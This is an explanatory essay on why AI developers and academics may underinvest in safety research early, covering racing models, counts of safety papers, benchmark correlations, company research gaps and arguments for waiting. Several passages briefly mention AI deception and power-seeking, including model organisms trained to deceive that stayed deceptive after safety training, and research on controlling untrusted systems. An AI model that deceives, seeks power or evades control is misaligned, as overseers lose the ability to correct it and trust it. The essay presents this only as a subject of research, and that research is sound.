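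An equilibrium depends on what one firm could gain by changing its own behaviour, so that comparison alone does not settle what the firms will do. Pacing cannot last below 5 percent, because a firm that races can always get at least what it would get if every firm raced. In this model, pacing also becomes an equilibrium at exactly 5 percent, so the payoff condition and the lower cutoff happen to coincide.

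The upper cutoff comes instead from a leading firm's ability to slow down alone. A firm with a lead controls the frontier, so it can escape the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed at which the threshold moves, even if its rival keeps racing. This means giving up half of its 20 percent growth, or 10 percent a year. Above a hazard of 10 percent, slowing down is worthwhile, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone if its rival will race regardless.

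Firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing even when they would have paced from the beginning. In this example, evenly matched firms will pause for safety to catch up only if the wait is shorter than about 20 months at a hazard of 7 percent, or almost four years at 12 percent. Firms that wait for the danger to become obvious can therefore miss the period in which they would still have been willing to pause.

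Faster safety progress encourages restraint because firms give up less growth by pacing. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the two cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Safety research outside the companies could therefore make them more cautious, but it would not guarantee restraint, since firms can still end up racing between the cutoffs.

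Hidden capabilities weaken restraint most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only after a fixed delay. In their example, at a hazard of 5.5 percent, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about a year, even though both would earn more by pacing than by racing. At 7 percent they can sustain it with delays of almost five years, and above 10 percent with any delay.

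A possible remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh name METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, as a candidate. Their version of the model excludes any harm a system could do before its release.

### Racing whatever the danger

In both of these models, enough danger makes firms hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the opposite result from a simple comparison between deploying AGI first and letting a rival do so. Let *V* be the prize for deploying first, *p* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the damage that each player suffers in a disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. If the second player gets nothing from a success, the payoffs are

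deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

waiting: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The difference is *pV* − *I*. The damage has cancelled out, so it has no influence on the decision, however large it is.

With *p* at 0.8, *D* at 400 and *I* at 10, a player prefers to deploy first whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 112.5. The range between those figures is the "suicide region". At a prize of 100, for instance, deploying first has an expected value of −10, compared with −80 for waiting. Doubling the damage to 800 raises the upper figure to 212.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

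The cancellation depends on the assumption that if a player waits, its rival deploys at the same risk. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that nobody loses anything if both do. A worse disaster then makes restraint easier. With damage of 400 and a prize of 100, a player would wait if it were more than 87.5 percent sure that the rival would too. With damage of 800, it would need to be only about 44 percent sure.

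Fudenberg and Koh allow for mutual restraint, and a firm that falls behind in their models keeps earning, whereas the loser in the suicide-region model gets nothing. The suicide-region paper defends its assumption that rivals won't both hold back by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to accelerate. That is plausible for two secretive state programmes close to a decisive breakthrough, but less so for a few companies that sell successive models to the public and can watch each other's releases.

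Even in the suicide-region model, a player that can verify that its rival is years from deployment has no need to hurry and can weigh the risk as a monopolist would. But a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore combines verification with prize-sharing. In the example with damage of 400, the second player would need about 47 percent of the prize to keep competition from causing deployment earlier than the players' joint interest would justify. A penalty for deploying an unsafe system could have the same effect, but it would have to be twice the damage each player would suffer, and no company or state could pay that after a global catastrophe.

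### Warning shots and unknown thresholds

Some people expect developers to become more careful after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a danger. The models differ on whether this happens, partly because a warning shot can reveal different things.

An incident that shows the hazard is higher than firms believed promotes restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. In the fixed-prize example, doubling the hazard lowers the limits on the frontier from 5.2 and 10 to about 3.4 and 5, and level firms that had already reached 6 would stop at once. In the moving-threshold example, raising the estimated hazard from 3 percent to 7 percent makes pacing possible but not certain, and raising it to 12 percent makes unconditional racing unsustainable. The three firms in the opening illustration would also start their safety programmes if an incident convinced them that the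 hazard was 7 percent instead of 3.

If the incident shows only that a disaster would be worse, it changes nothing in the suicide-region model, because the damage cancels out. It can even speed up the race if each player trusts its own system more than its rival's. If each believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, deploying first seems to lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. This additional reason to deploy first is worth 40 when the damage is 400 and 80 when it is 800. The players who worry most about a catastrophe and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

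*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments or players to change the payoffs, for example through liability or prize-sharing. This is slightly too strong, even under the model's own assumptions. A warning shot that lowered players' estimate of the chance of a safe system from 80 to 40 percent would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 25. That would prevent races for prizes between those values, but not a race for a prize of 100.

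A different obstacle arises if the danger persists after firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variation in which each advance permanently raises the yearly hazard. Suppose the next step would add one percentage point to the hazard and the firm discounts future profits at 5 percent a year. If the existing hazard is 5 percent, the step has to raise profits by about 10 percent to be worthwhile. If the existing hazard is 15 percent, about 5 percent is enough, because the firm already expects to lose most of its future profits and so has less to lose. A warning shot could therefore prolong the race if it revealed that the existing danger was high. Evidence would restrain the race only if it showed that the next step would add a lot of danger.

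All of these conclusions come from changing a number in the model and solving it again. None of the models includes survivable incidents during the race, so they provide no estimate of how likely a warning shot is to come before an irreversible disaster. Even if one does come first, it gives firms a motive to invest in safety but cannot recover the time they have lost on work that takes years.

Firms may get no warning because nobody knows where the risk threshold lies. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe the hazard as if disaster struck when the frontier crossed an unknown level. Suppose this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The chance of hitting it in the next unit is then about 1 percent at the start, 2 percent at 50 and 10 percent at 90. A firm that gained 10 percent in profit from each unit would continue to 90, by which point nine out of ten such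 races would have ended in disaster. Reaching 50 safely would be no evidence that the next step was safe, because that step would be twice as dangerous as the first.

If every step carried the same risk and brought the same proportional gain, firms would either stop immediately or never stop. Firms would therefore race first and hold back later only if the risk rises or the gains shrink as capability grows.

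Uncertainty about the hazard does not by itself justify waiting to spend on safety, because a firm's own interest can favour spending before it has proof of danger. Suppose the single firm with $100 billion at stake thinks this year's hazard is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 7.5 percent. The average is 4 percent, twice its break-even point, so it should pay for the programme now, even though there is an even chance that the money will be wasted.

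### Waiting to learn

Waiting can also be the cautious choice, if developers learn how to use a technology safely before they deploy it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level each period. At the top level, deployment is perfectly safe. Below it, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

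In this model, the danger of the technology is a reason to wait. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, so losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. One state is at the middle level and the other at the bottom. If the most powerful version available to a state has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader also waits, and if its rival catches up, both use weaker versions.

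Safety research can therefore increase the overall risk. With the values in this example and both states at the middle level, the formulas imply that lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 20 percent would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 9 to about 21 percent. At 22 percent, the states can settle on the weaker and safer version, but at 20 percent, each would abandon it for the more powerful one. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous. Further safety improvements would then reduce the chance of disaster, because the states would already be deploying the powerful version.

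This effect is strongest where developers are still holding back. When enmity is high, states deploy powerful versions anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they have a larger one. Following that advice would be risky because researchers would need to know how close a developer is to deploying and how much difference the advance would make.

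The model also qualifies the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a close race is the most dangerous kind. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can compete with a version it understands well. A state that is moderately behind may be able to win only by deploying its best system before it knows how to use it safely. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster. If enmity is high and even basic versions are effective, the risk falls when the weaker state catches up. If enmity is low, however, the weaker state waits, and the risk rises when it catches up.

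Both main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Even then, the reward for winning is enough to make states deploy too early.

### Restraint without a safety budget

None of these models directly shows that firms postpone spending on safety. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose only when to stop or how fast to advance, while Stafford and colleagues fix the chance of learning in each period and assume that learning requires no spending. The models explain why developers might wait until late to slow down or stop, but not whether they would also delay funding safety research.

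*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* outlines one way to add the missing choice of how much to spend on safety. Players would pay to speed up safety research, with each additional dollar achieving less than the one before. If they paid different amounts, one player's system would be safer, giving that player its own reason to deploy first. The paper leaves the full analysis to companion work.

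The moving-threshold example roughly illustrates how spending might respond to danger. Suppose firms could pay to make the threshold rise at 60 percent of full speed instead of 50. At a hazard of 3 percent, where firms race, the improvement would be worth nothing to them, because they would still be above the threshold and the hazard in the example is the same at any distance above it. The threshold would have to rise at more than 70 percent of full speed before pacing paid better than racing. At a hazard of 12 percent, firms pace, so they can advance only as fast as the threshold rises. The same improvement would then raise each firm's value from 10 to about 11.1 times its current yearly profit.

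A firm would then pay up to 1.1 years' profit for research worth 2.2 years' profit to the two firms together. The amount it would pay would rise suddenly when the firms switched from racing to pacing, but it would still be too low. The sudden rise is partly due to the simplified hazard. If the danger grew with the distance above the threshold, racing firms would also gain something from faster safety progress, and some spending would begin earlier.

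## The incentives of academic researchers

Companies may pay little for safety research while they race, but universities could do the research instead. An academic who works on safety loses no customers to a rival, so premise 2, that safety work slows a developer down, hardly applies. Premise 3, that others get much of the benefit, applies even more strongly to academics than to firms. In the opening example, the firm that funded a safety programme got $20 million back, but an academic who published the same method would get none of that. Academics earn publications, posts and grants, which depend on what reviewers, hiring committees and funders value.

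As AI becomes more dangerous, firms have more to lose, which brings them closer to paying for safety work whatever anyone else thinks. But an academic's career prospects change only when reviewers, committees and funders react to the danger. If they reward only work on present problems, academics may start safety work even later than firms, though one far-sighted funder can get some academics to start years earlier.

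### How much research is about safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. It uses a language model to sort them into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covers risks from the most advanced systems and from systems that pursue unintended goals. Fairness and general reliability have separate classes.

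| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| **2020** | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| **2021** | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| **2022** | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| **2023** | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| **2024** | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| **2025** | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| **2026 (without NeurIPS)** | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. The number nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The release made the abilities and failures of language models widely visible. That timing fits the argument that safety investment lags behind capabilities, but capable chatbots also gave researchers something new to test, so some of these papers could not have been written earlier. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety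 work appears.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. Its *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real use. Work on bias, explainability and noisy data qualifies, but most privacy research does not. On this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. Safety output grew by 312 percent over the period. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave a share of 2 percent, for 2017 to 2022. Because the two periods overlap by five years, the share would have changed little even if safety research had been growing faster than AI research overall.

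Research on language models has grown faster than safety research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that it grew by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024, from a very low base. The tables in ETO's *AI safety* show that over the same years the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66 percent and the number with Chinese authors by 365 percent.

Estimates of how fast AI safety research is growing depend heavily on how it is defined. Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes yearly statistics on the field, counts papers on "responsible AI", which in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability as well as safety and security. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 992 such papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29 percent. In the narrower conference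 count, safety papers increased by 266 percent between the same two years.

### What careers reward

The usual explanation is that universities hire machine-learning researchers for their papers at a few conferences, where reviewers prefer results they can measure. It is harder to measure accidents prevented than improvements in a model's accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, as an implicit competition that influences where effort and money go. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists a field's incentives among the factors that affect safety, including whether the field rewards safety improvements that do not advance capabilities.

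Neither paper measures how safety work affects a researcher's career. The conference count doesn't establish this effect either, because it includes only accepted papers. Safety papers may have been scarce before 2024 because reviewers rejected them or because few people wrote any.

Citations provide some evidence against the usual account. The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Suppose a doctoral student thinks a capability paper has a 50 percent chance of acceptance and a safety paper has a 30 percent chance, and that rejected papers earn no citations. At ETO's averages, the safety paper would bring slightly more citations on average, 8.4 compared with 8. However, a few famous papers can raise an average, and a student who needs two acceptances to get a job may prefer the capability paper because it is more likely to be accepted.

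Scientists also race for priority, since the second team to report a result usually gets much less credit than the first. This corresponds to high enmity in the two-team model, and it could lead them to skip checks and avoid projects that take years. But safety results also earn credit for being first, so a race for priority does not in itself favour capability research. It would delay safety work only if safety projects took longer or had less certain results than capability projects. The paper counts contain no evidence on either point.

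### Safety scores that follow capability

If careers reward measurable progress, safety researchers have a reason to build safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues tested whether scores on such benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. From the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, they calculated the single weighted score that best captured the differences between the models. That score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score.

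A correlation of 100 percent would mean an identical ranking, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5 percent. Selected safety results follow.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of everyday ethics** | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
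| **Giving answers that people prefer** | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| **Avoiding social stereotypes** | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| **Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards** | TAP | −42.8% |
| **Not telling users what they want to hear** | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| **Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons** | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied largely followed models' general capabilities. A developer can raise its scores on those benchmarks simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They suggest that companies do this for public relations and academics do it to win grants, but they do not measure how often either happens.

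The finding is about benchmarks and does not show that half of all safety papers contribute nothing to safety. A paper can compare one model's results before and after applying a new technique, and a more capable model cannot then explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this for one measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The measure has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across different models, but it can still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model. They reply that researchers have often ignored such limits on a benchmark's use once it became popular.

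Defenders of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, object that their techniques could solve problems that capability alone would not. Ren and colleagues answer that the field's usual tests do not isolate those problems. Scores on one such test, a set of graduate-level science questions, have a 77.7 percent correlation with capability. The techniques might still work even if the tests are flawed.

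The study also leaves out interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, more than any other area. The rise in safety papers may well overstate progress, but these correlations cannot show by how much. The study's models are from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change.

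These results also matter for deciding when to do research. If greater capability will fix a problem anyway, researchers can leave it alone. Problems that have a negative correlation with capability, such as knowledge useful for weapons, get worse as models improve, so the case for starting early is stronger.

### Studying systems that nobody has built

Safety research can lag behind capabilities because researchers cannot run experiments on systems that do not yet exist. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of power-seeking, the concern that an AI system might gather money or influence because these help with almost any goal. There were few real cases to examine in 2024. Delaney et al. expected companies to study the problem more once systems showed such behaviour, partly because experiments would then be easier.

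Early researchers mostly worked on theory. Foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of the events recorded in *A genealogy of AI safety* for 2005 to 2013, but only 6 percent for 2024 to 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had promoted mathematical work on the nature of intelligent agents, moved away from this work after losing confidence that it would produce significant results in time.

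Studying a danger that doesn't exist yet is harder but still possible, because researchers can sometimes create a small version of it. In work on model organisms, they deliberately train a fairly simple model to have a harmful trait. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Reviewers may also find it harder to judge claims about systems that nobody has built, though this is a plausible assumption without supporting data.

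Once dangerous systems exist, companies own them. Delaney and colleagues note that academics sometimes cannot access the largest models, and companies have recently disclosed less about their models. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about training data and computing power.

This affects some topics less than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability well suited to universities because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to publication. It ranks first in the conference count, which fits that view, although companies with full access to their own models also publish a lot of interpretability research. Academics can also get access to these models by working with company staff. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the safety papers in the conference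 count, but the company led only 42 of them.

Academics have the least access to AI systems when those systems are most dangerous, so poor access does not explain why they would start safety research late. If anything, it is a reason to start early, while the systems worth studying are still small enough for a university to run. Academics who wait for clear danger may be unable to examine the systems that pose it.

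### Who paid for the early work

Some academics did start early. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a system fail, was the largest area of safety research at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022. Image-recognition systems already failed in this way and anyone could reproduce the failures, so curiosity about a present fault was enough to motivate the work. That makes this early start weaker evidence against the lag argument. Research on deception and scheming by AI systems, which concerns later dangers, grew from almost nothing.

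Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for starting safety research before dangerous systems arrive. Researchers without access to such systems can still design tests that attract others to a problem, make safety features easier for later developers to add, and establish safety as a normal concern of the field. They cite the internet, which remains less secure because the designers of many early protocols did not build in security. It is disputed whether particular results from early research will still be useful by the time dangerous systems exist.

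Philanthropists paid for part of the early research. In the conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a listed safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10.

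These figures support a modified version of the argument, in which ordinary academic incentives produced little early safety work and a small group with unusual motives produced much of what there was. Most of the growth since then has come from researchers outside that group, who began working on safety after the problem became visible. But the 2019 figure covers only nine papers, and the search missed some links.

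The claim that grants follow visible problems has less support, because the count does not track public grants over time. The claim also has at least one exception, a British government agency's £59 million commitment to a long-term programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Some reviewers of the study by Delaney and colleagues considered this project particularly ambitious.

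Open Philanthropy also funds some of the people who measure the field. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that it gave over $100 million to the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. The funding does not make ETO's figures wrong, but a finding that safety research is scarce suits a funder that wants more of it.

### Areas that companies leave empty

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which research would still need outside money. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies, then assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 areas. The table compares their results with the closest categories in the conference count, which also includes some company papers.

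| Area | Company papers (of 80) | Conference papers (of 2,328) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training with human feedback, and oversight** | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| **Interpretability** | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| **Robustness and red-teaming (simulated attacks)** | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| **Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies** | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| **Power-seeking** | 3 (4%) | no separate category |
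| **Honesty and deception** | 3 (4%) | 34 (1%) |
| **Safety by design** | 2 (3%) | 27 (1%) |
| **Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge)** | 2 (3%) | no separate category |
| **Model organisms** | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| **Interactions between AI systems** | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| **Control (limiting harm from untrusted systems)** | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

Because companies keep some research secret, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each area would improve a firm's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback does all three. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots far more helpful. Delaney's group expected companies to keep favouring versions with quick returns over speculative ones.

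The study predicted that three areas would stay neglected. Research on model organisms may alarm the public, and it could make a company easier to sue by showing that the company knew of a danger. When several firms' systems cause harm together, it may be unclear which firm is to blame, so each has less reason to study how the systems interact. Safety by design, which replaces current methods with ones that are safer from the start, could take many years and produce less capable systems at first. The study's outlook was better for control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, where it found fewer obstacles or predicted that firms' interest would grow.

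A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share classified as safety research was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The study calls OpenAI's rise rational for a company whose models are becoming more powerful. But titles reveal little about how much work is behind them, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams now publish more.

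Judging by the conference figures, academics have filled few of the gaps. They have done some work on interactions between AI systems, but control and model organisms together make up only 14 of the 2,328 conference papers. Academics do not face a company's legal risks, and small models are often enough for experiments with model organisms, so neither liability nor poor access explains the shortage of model organisms papers. The low count for the two areas may be partly because both are new and partly because it excludes preprints and workshop papers.

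## The case for later safety work, and the reply

A research area can stay small because nobody will pay for it, or because it is too early to do the work well. If it is too early, even a developer with no rivals would wait. Robin Hanson has argued for waiting on these grounds since before the current AI boom. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would at some point deserve a fair amount of effort, but he objected to starting so far ahead.

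### More knowledge and more money

Hanson's first reason for waiting is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI systems would work, who would sell them or how they would fit into the economy, and he expected useful safety work to start from concrete designs. His essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm could do more damage before investors cut off its money, but investors already have ways of dealing with managers who stop answering to them. Hanson sees little point in planning better ways long before anyone has watched AI systems do such jobs, because controlling earlier systems has usually depended on that kind of detailed knowledge.

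Hanson also imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They could not have studied these problems, and any specialists they trained would have died centuries too soon. He concludes that people should start building a research field only about as long before the danger arrives as the field takes to build. This rule can also favour starting now, as when a field takes 15 years to build and the danger is 15 years away.

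His other reason is that money can earn a return in the meantime. At 5 percent a year, $1 million grows to about $1.6 million in ten years. Unless research becomes more expensive, a dollar therefore has to achieve at least 1.6 times as much today as it would in ten years to justify spending it now.

Hanson accepts that early work would make sense if AI could leap from harmless to uncontrollable in one step, because all the useful work would then have to come before the leap. Even if the average wait were two centuries, an unpredictable leap would have a half percent chance of coming in any given year, which he agrees would be high enough to justify acting. But he considers such a leap unlikely, since most innovation consists of many small improvements. For instance, the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the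 total gain.

Even smooth progress can be too fast for safety research. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and many research projects take longer than that. Hanson's case also depended on his 2019 estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Researchers can now study advanced systems in detail, so someone who accepts his argument has less reason to wait in 2026 than in 2019.

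### Better tools for safety research

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two further reasons why later safety research might achieve more. Researchers often find it hard to tell whether results from weak models also hold for stronger ones, and later researchers will have stronger models to study. Capable AI can also do some of the research itself. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher of roughly human ability and use it to make more powerful systems act as their developers intend. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, but Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people oversee other AI systems.

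Suppose such tools double a safety researcher's output every year. A month of work three years from now would then achieve as much as eight months of work today, and a funder who could pay for only one month would do better to wait, provided nothing went wrong in the meantime. But the same tools would also speed up capability research. If it also became eight times as fast, developers would pass through each level of capability in an eighth of the time, and safety researchers would get no more done at each level than they do now.

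### Richer societies buy more safety

Some economists who study growth also expect safety spending to come late, because richer people value safety more. In a 2016 model by Charles Jones, researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. As people become richer, each additional purchase adds less to their welfare and each year of life is worth more to them. If the value of additional purchases falls fast enough, researchers shift towards saving lives.

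Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this idea to disasters that would end civilisation. New technology makes society richer but also more dangerous, and a planner decides how much of it to use. If the level of technology is *A* and the planner uses a share *x* of it, consumption is *Ax* and the hazard is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β

where α is positive and β is greater than both α and 1. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2, and that technology becomes four times as powerful. If the planner uses all of it, the hazard quadruples. If the planner uses half, the hazard stays where it was and consumption still doubles. If the planner uses only a quarter, consumption stays where it was and the hazard falls to a quarter.

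How much consumption the planner gives up for safety depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Suppose that a life with consumption *C* is worth 1 − 1/*C* and that death is worth zero. A person with consumption of 2 would give up about 1 percent of it to remove a 1 percent chance of death, while a person with consumption of 10 would give up about 8 percent. If the value of life rose with the logarithm of consumption instead, the shares would be about 0.7 and 2.3 percent. Richer people give up a larger share in both cases, but the share rises much more when the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

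Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call safety a luxury. In their model, the planner accepts new risks while society is fairly poor and reduces them once it is rich, so the hazard rises and then falls. If the value of consumption falls quickly enough, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner suggests that people today may live in a "time of perils", when they have technology that could destroy them but are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. He adds that a disaster may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

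These models give only limited support to delaying AI safety work. In the 2024 model, the planner can lower the hazard at once by using less of the available technology, so the model omits premise 5, that developers cannot quickly catch up on safety work. The wealth effect applies to people but not to firms, because a profit-maximising firm values its billionth dollar as much as its first. Wealth also normally grows slowly, and at 2 percent a year, incomes take 35 years to double.

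Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the prospect of faster growth leads the planner in the model to take stricter precautions immediately, because there is a more valuable future to protect. By this reasoning, if AI made growth much faster, there would be a reason to spend more on safety in advance.

### Waiting for a threshold

If-then commitments apply the case for waiting to company policy. A company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises that if one of its models has this ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or developing it further. For example, if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the company might first need filters that block such help and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies of this kind.

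Waiting lets a company pay only for the precautions it turns out to need. It also lets people who disagree about when the danger will come agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who expects no dangerous model for a century gives up almost nothing by agreeing in advance to act if one appears. For a single firm, a sensible threshold would be the point at which a safeguard becomes worth its cost.

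Such a policy works only if the company measures capabilities in time, has its safeguards ready in time and is willing to stop if they aren't. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 100 on some test and that scores rise by 5 points a month. The company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes a given score just after a test, so the score rises by 45 points in the nine months before the safeguards are ready. The company therefore has to start building when a model scores 55. If scores rose by 10 points a month, it would have to start at 10, so the policy would allow very little delay.

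A company that is willing to pause development can start building safeguards later. If scores rise by 5 points a month, it could set the trigger for that work at 85. It would find out that a model had passed the trigger by the time one scored 100, and it could then pause for six months while it built the safeguards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the willingness to stop matters so much. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a moving threshold, development is safe only up to a certain level of capability. A developer uses tests to find out when it is about to pass that level, and then has to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that knowing a system is unsafe helps little if nobody can stop its development or release. A race weakens the willingness to stop, and a company can also rewrite its own policy as the threshold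 approaches.

The example covers only safeguards that the company already knows how to build. If-then commitments are a reasonable way to time spending on familiar precautions, such as hiring security staff or installing filters. They are a poor way to decide when to start looking for methods that nobody has found yet, because a company can't plan when it will make a discovery.

### What a year of research protects

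The main reply to the case for waiting is that safety research can protect more than the systems that exist when researchers do it. A method for finding hidden goals in this year's models may also work on next year's, which will be more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers every later hazard in proportion:

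hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of knowledge. In the baseline, *S* grows by about 0.086 a month when a developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, so a year of research multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36. That would cut a hazard of 1 percent a month to 0.36 percent and a later hazard of 10 percent a month to 3.6 percent. Most of the benefit of early research therefore comes later, when systems are more dangerous.

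Gan applies the model to an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At first the developer uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. It can then do more safety research by serving customers less, without slowing capability research. In the main comparison, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the period, or about two months' worth.

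| Safety research | Chance of catastrophe, higher-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| **5% of computing power throughout** | 75% | 25% |
| **Constant 14.8%, funded by customers** | 58% | 16% |
| **Mostly early, at the same cost to customers** | 51% | 14% |

The difference between the bottom two rows is due to timing alone. In the higher-risk case, the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points, and moving safety research earlier accounts for almost 7 of them. The best schedule that Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. Early research protects against most of the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

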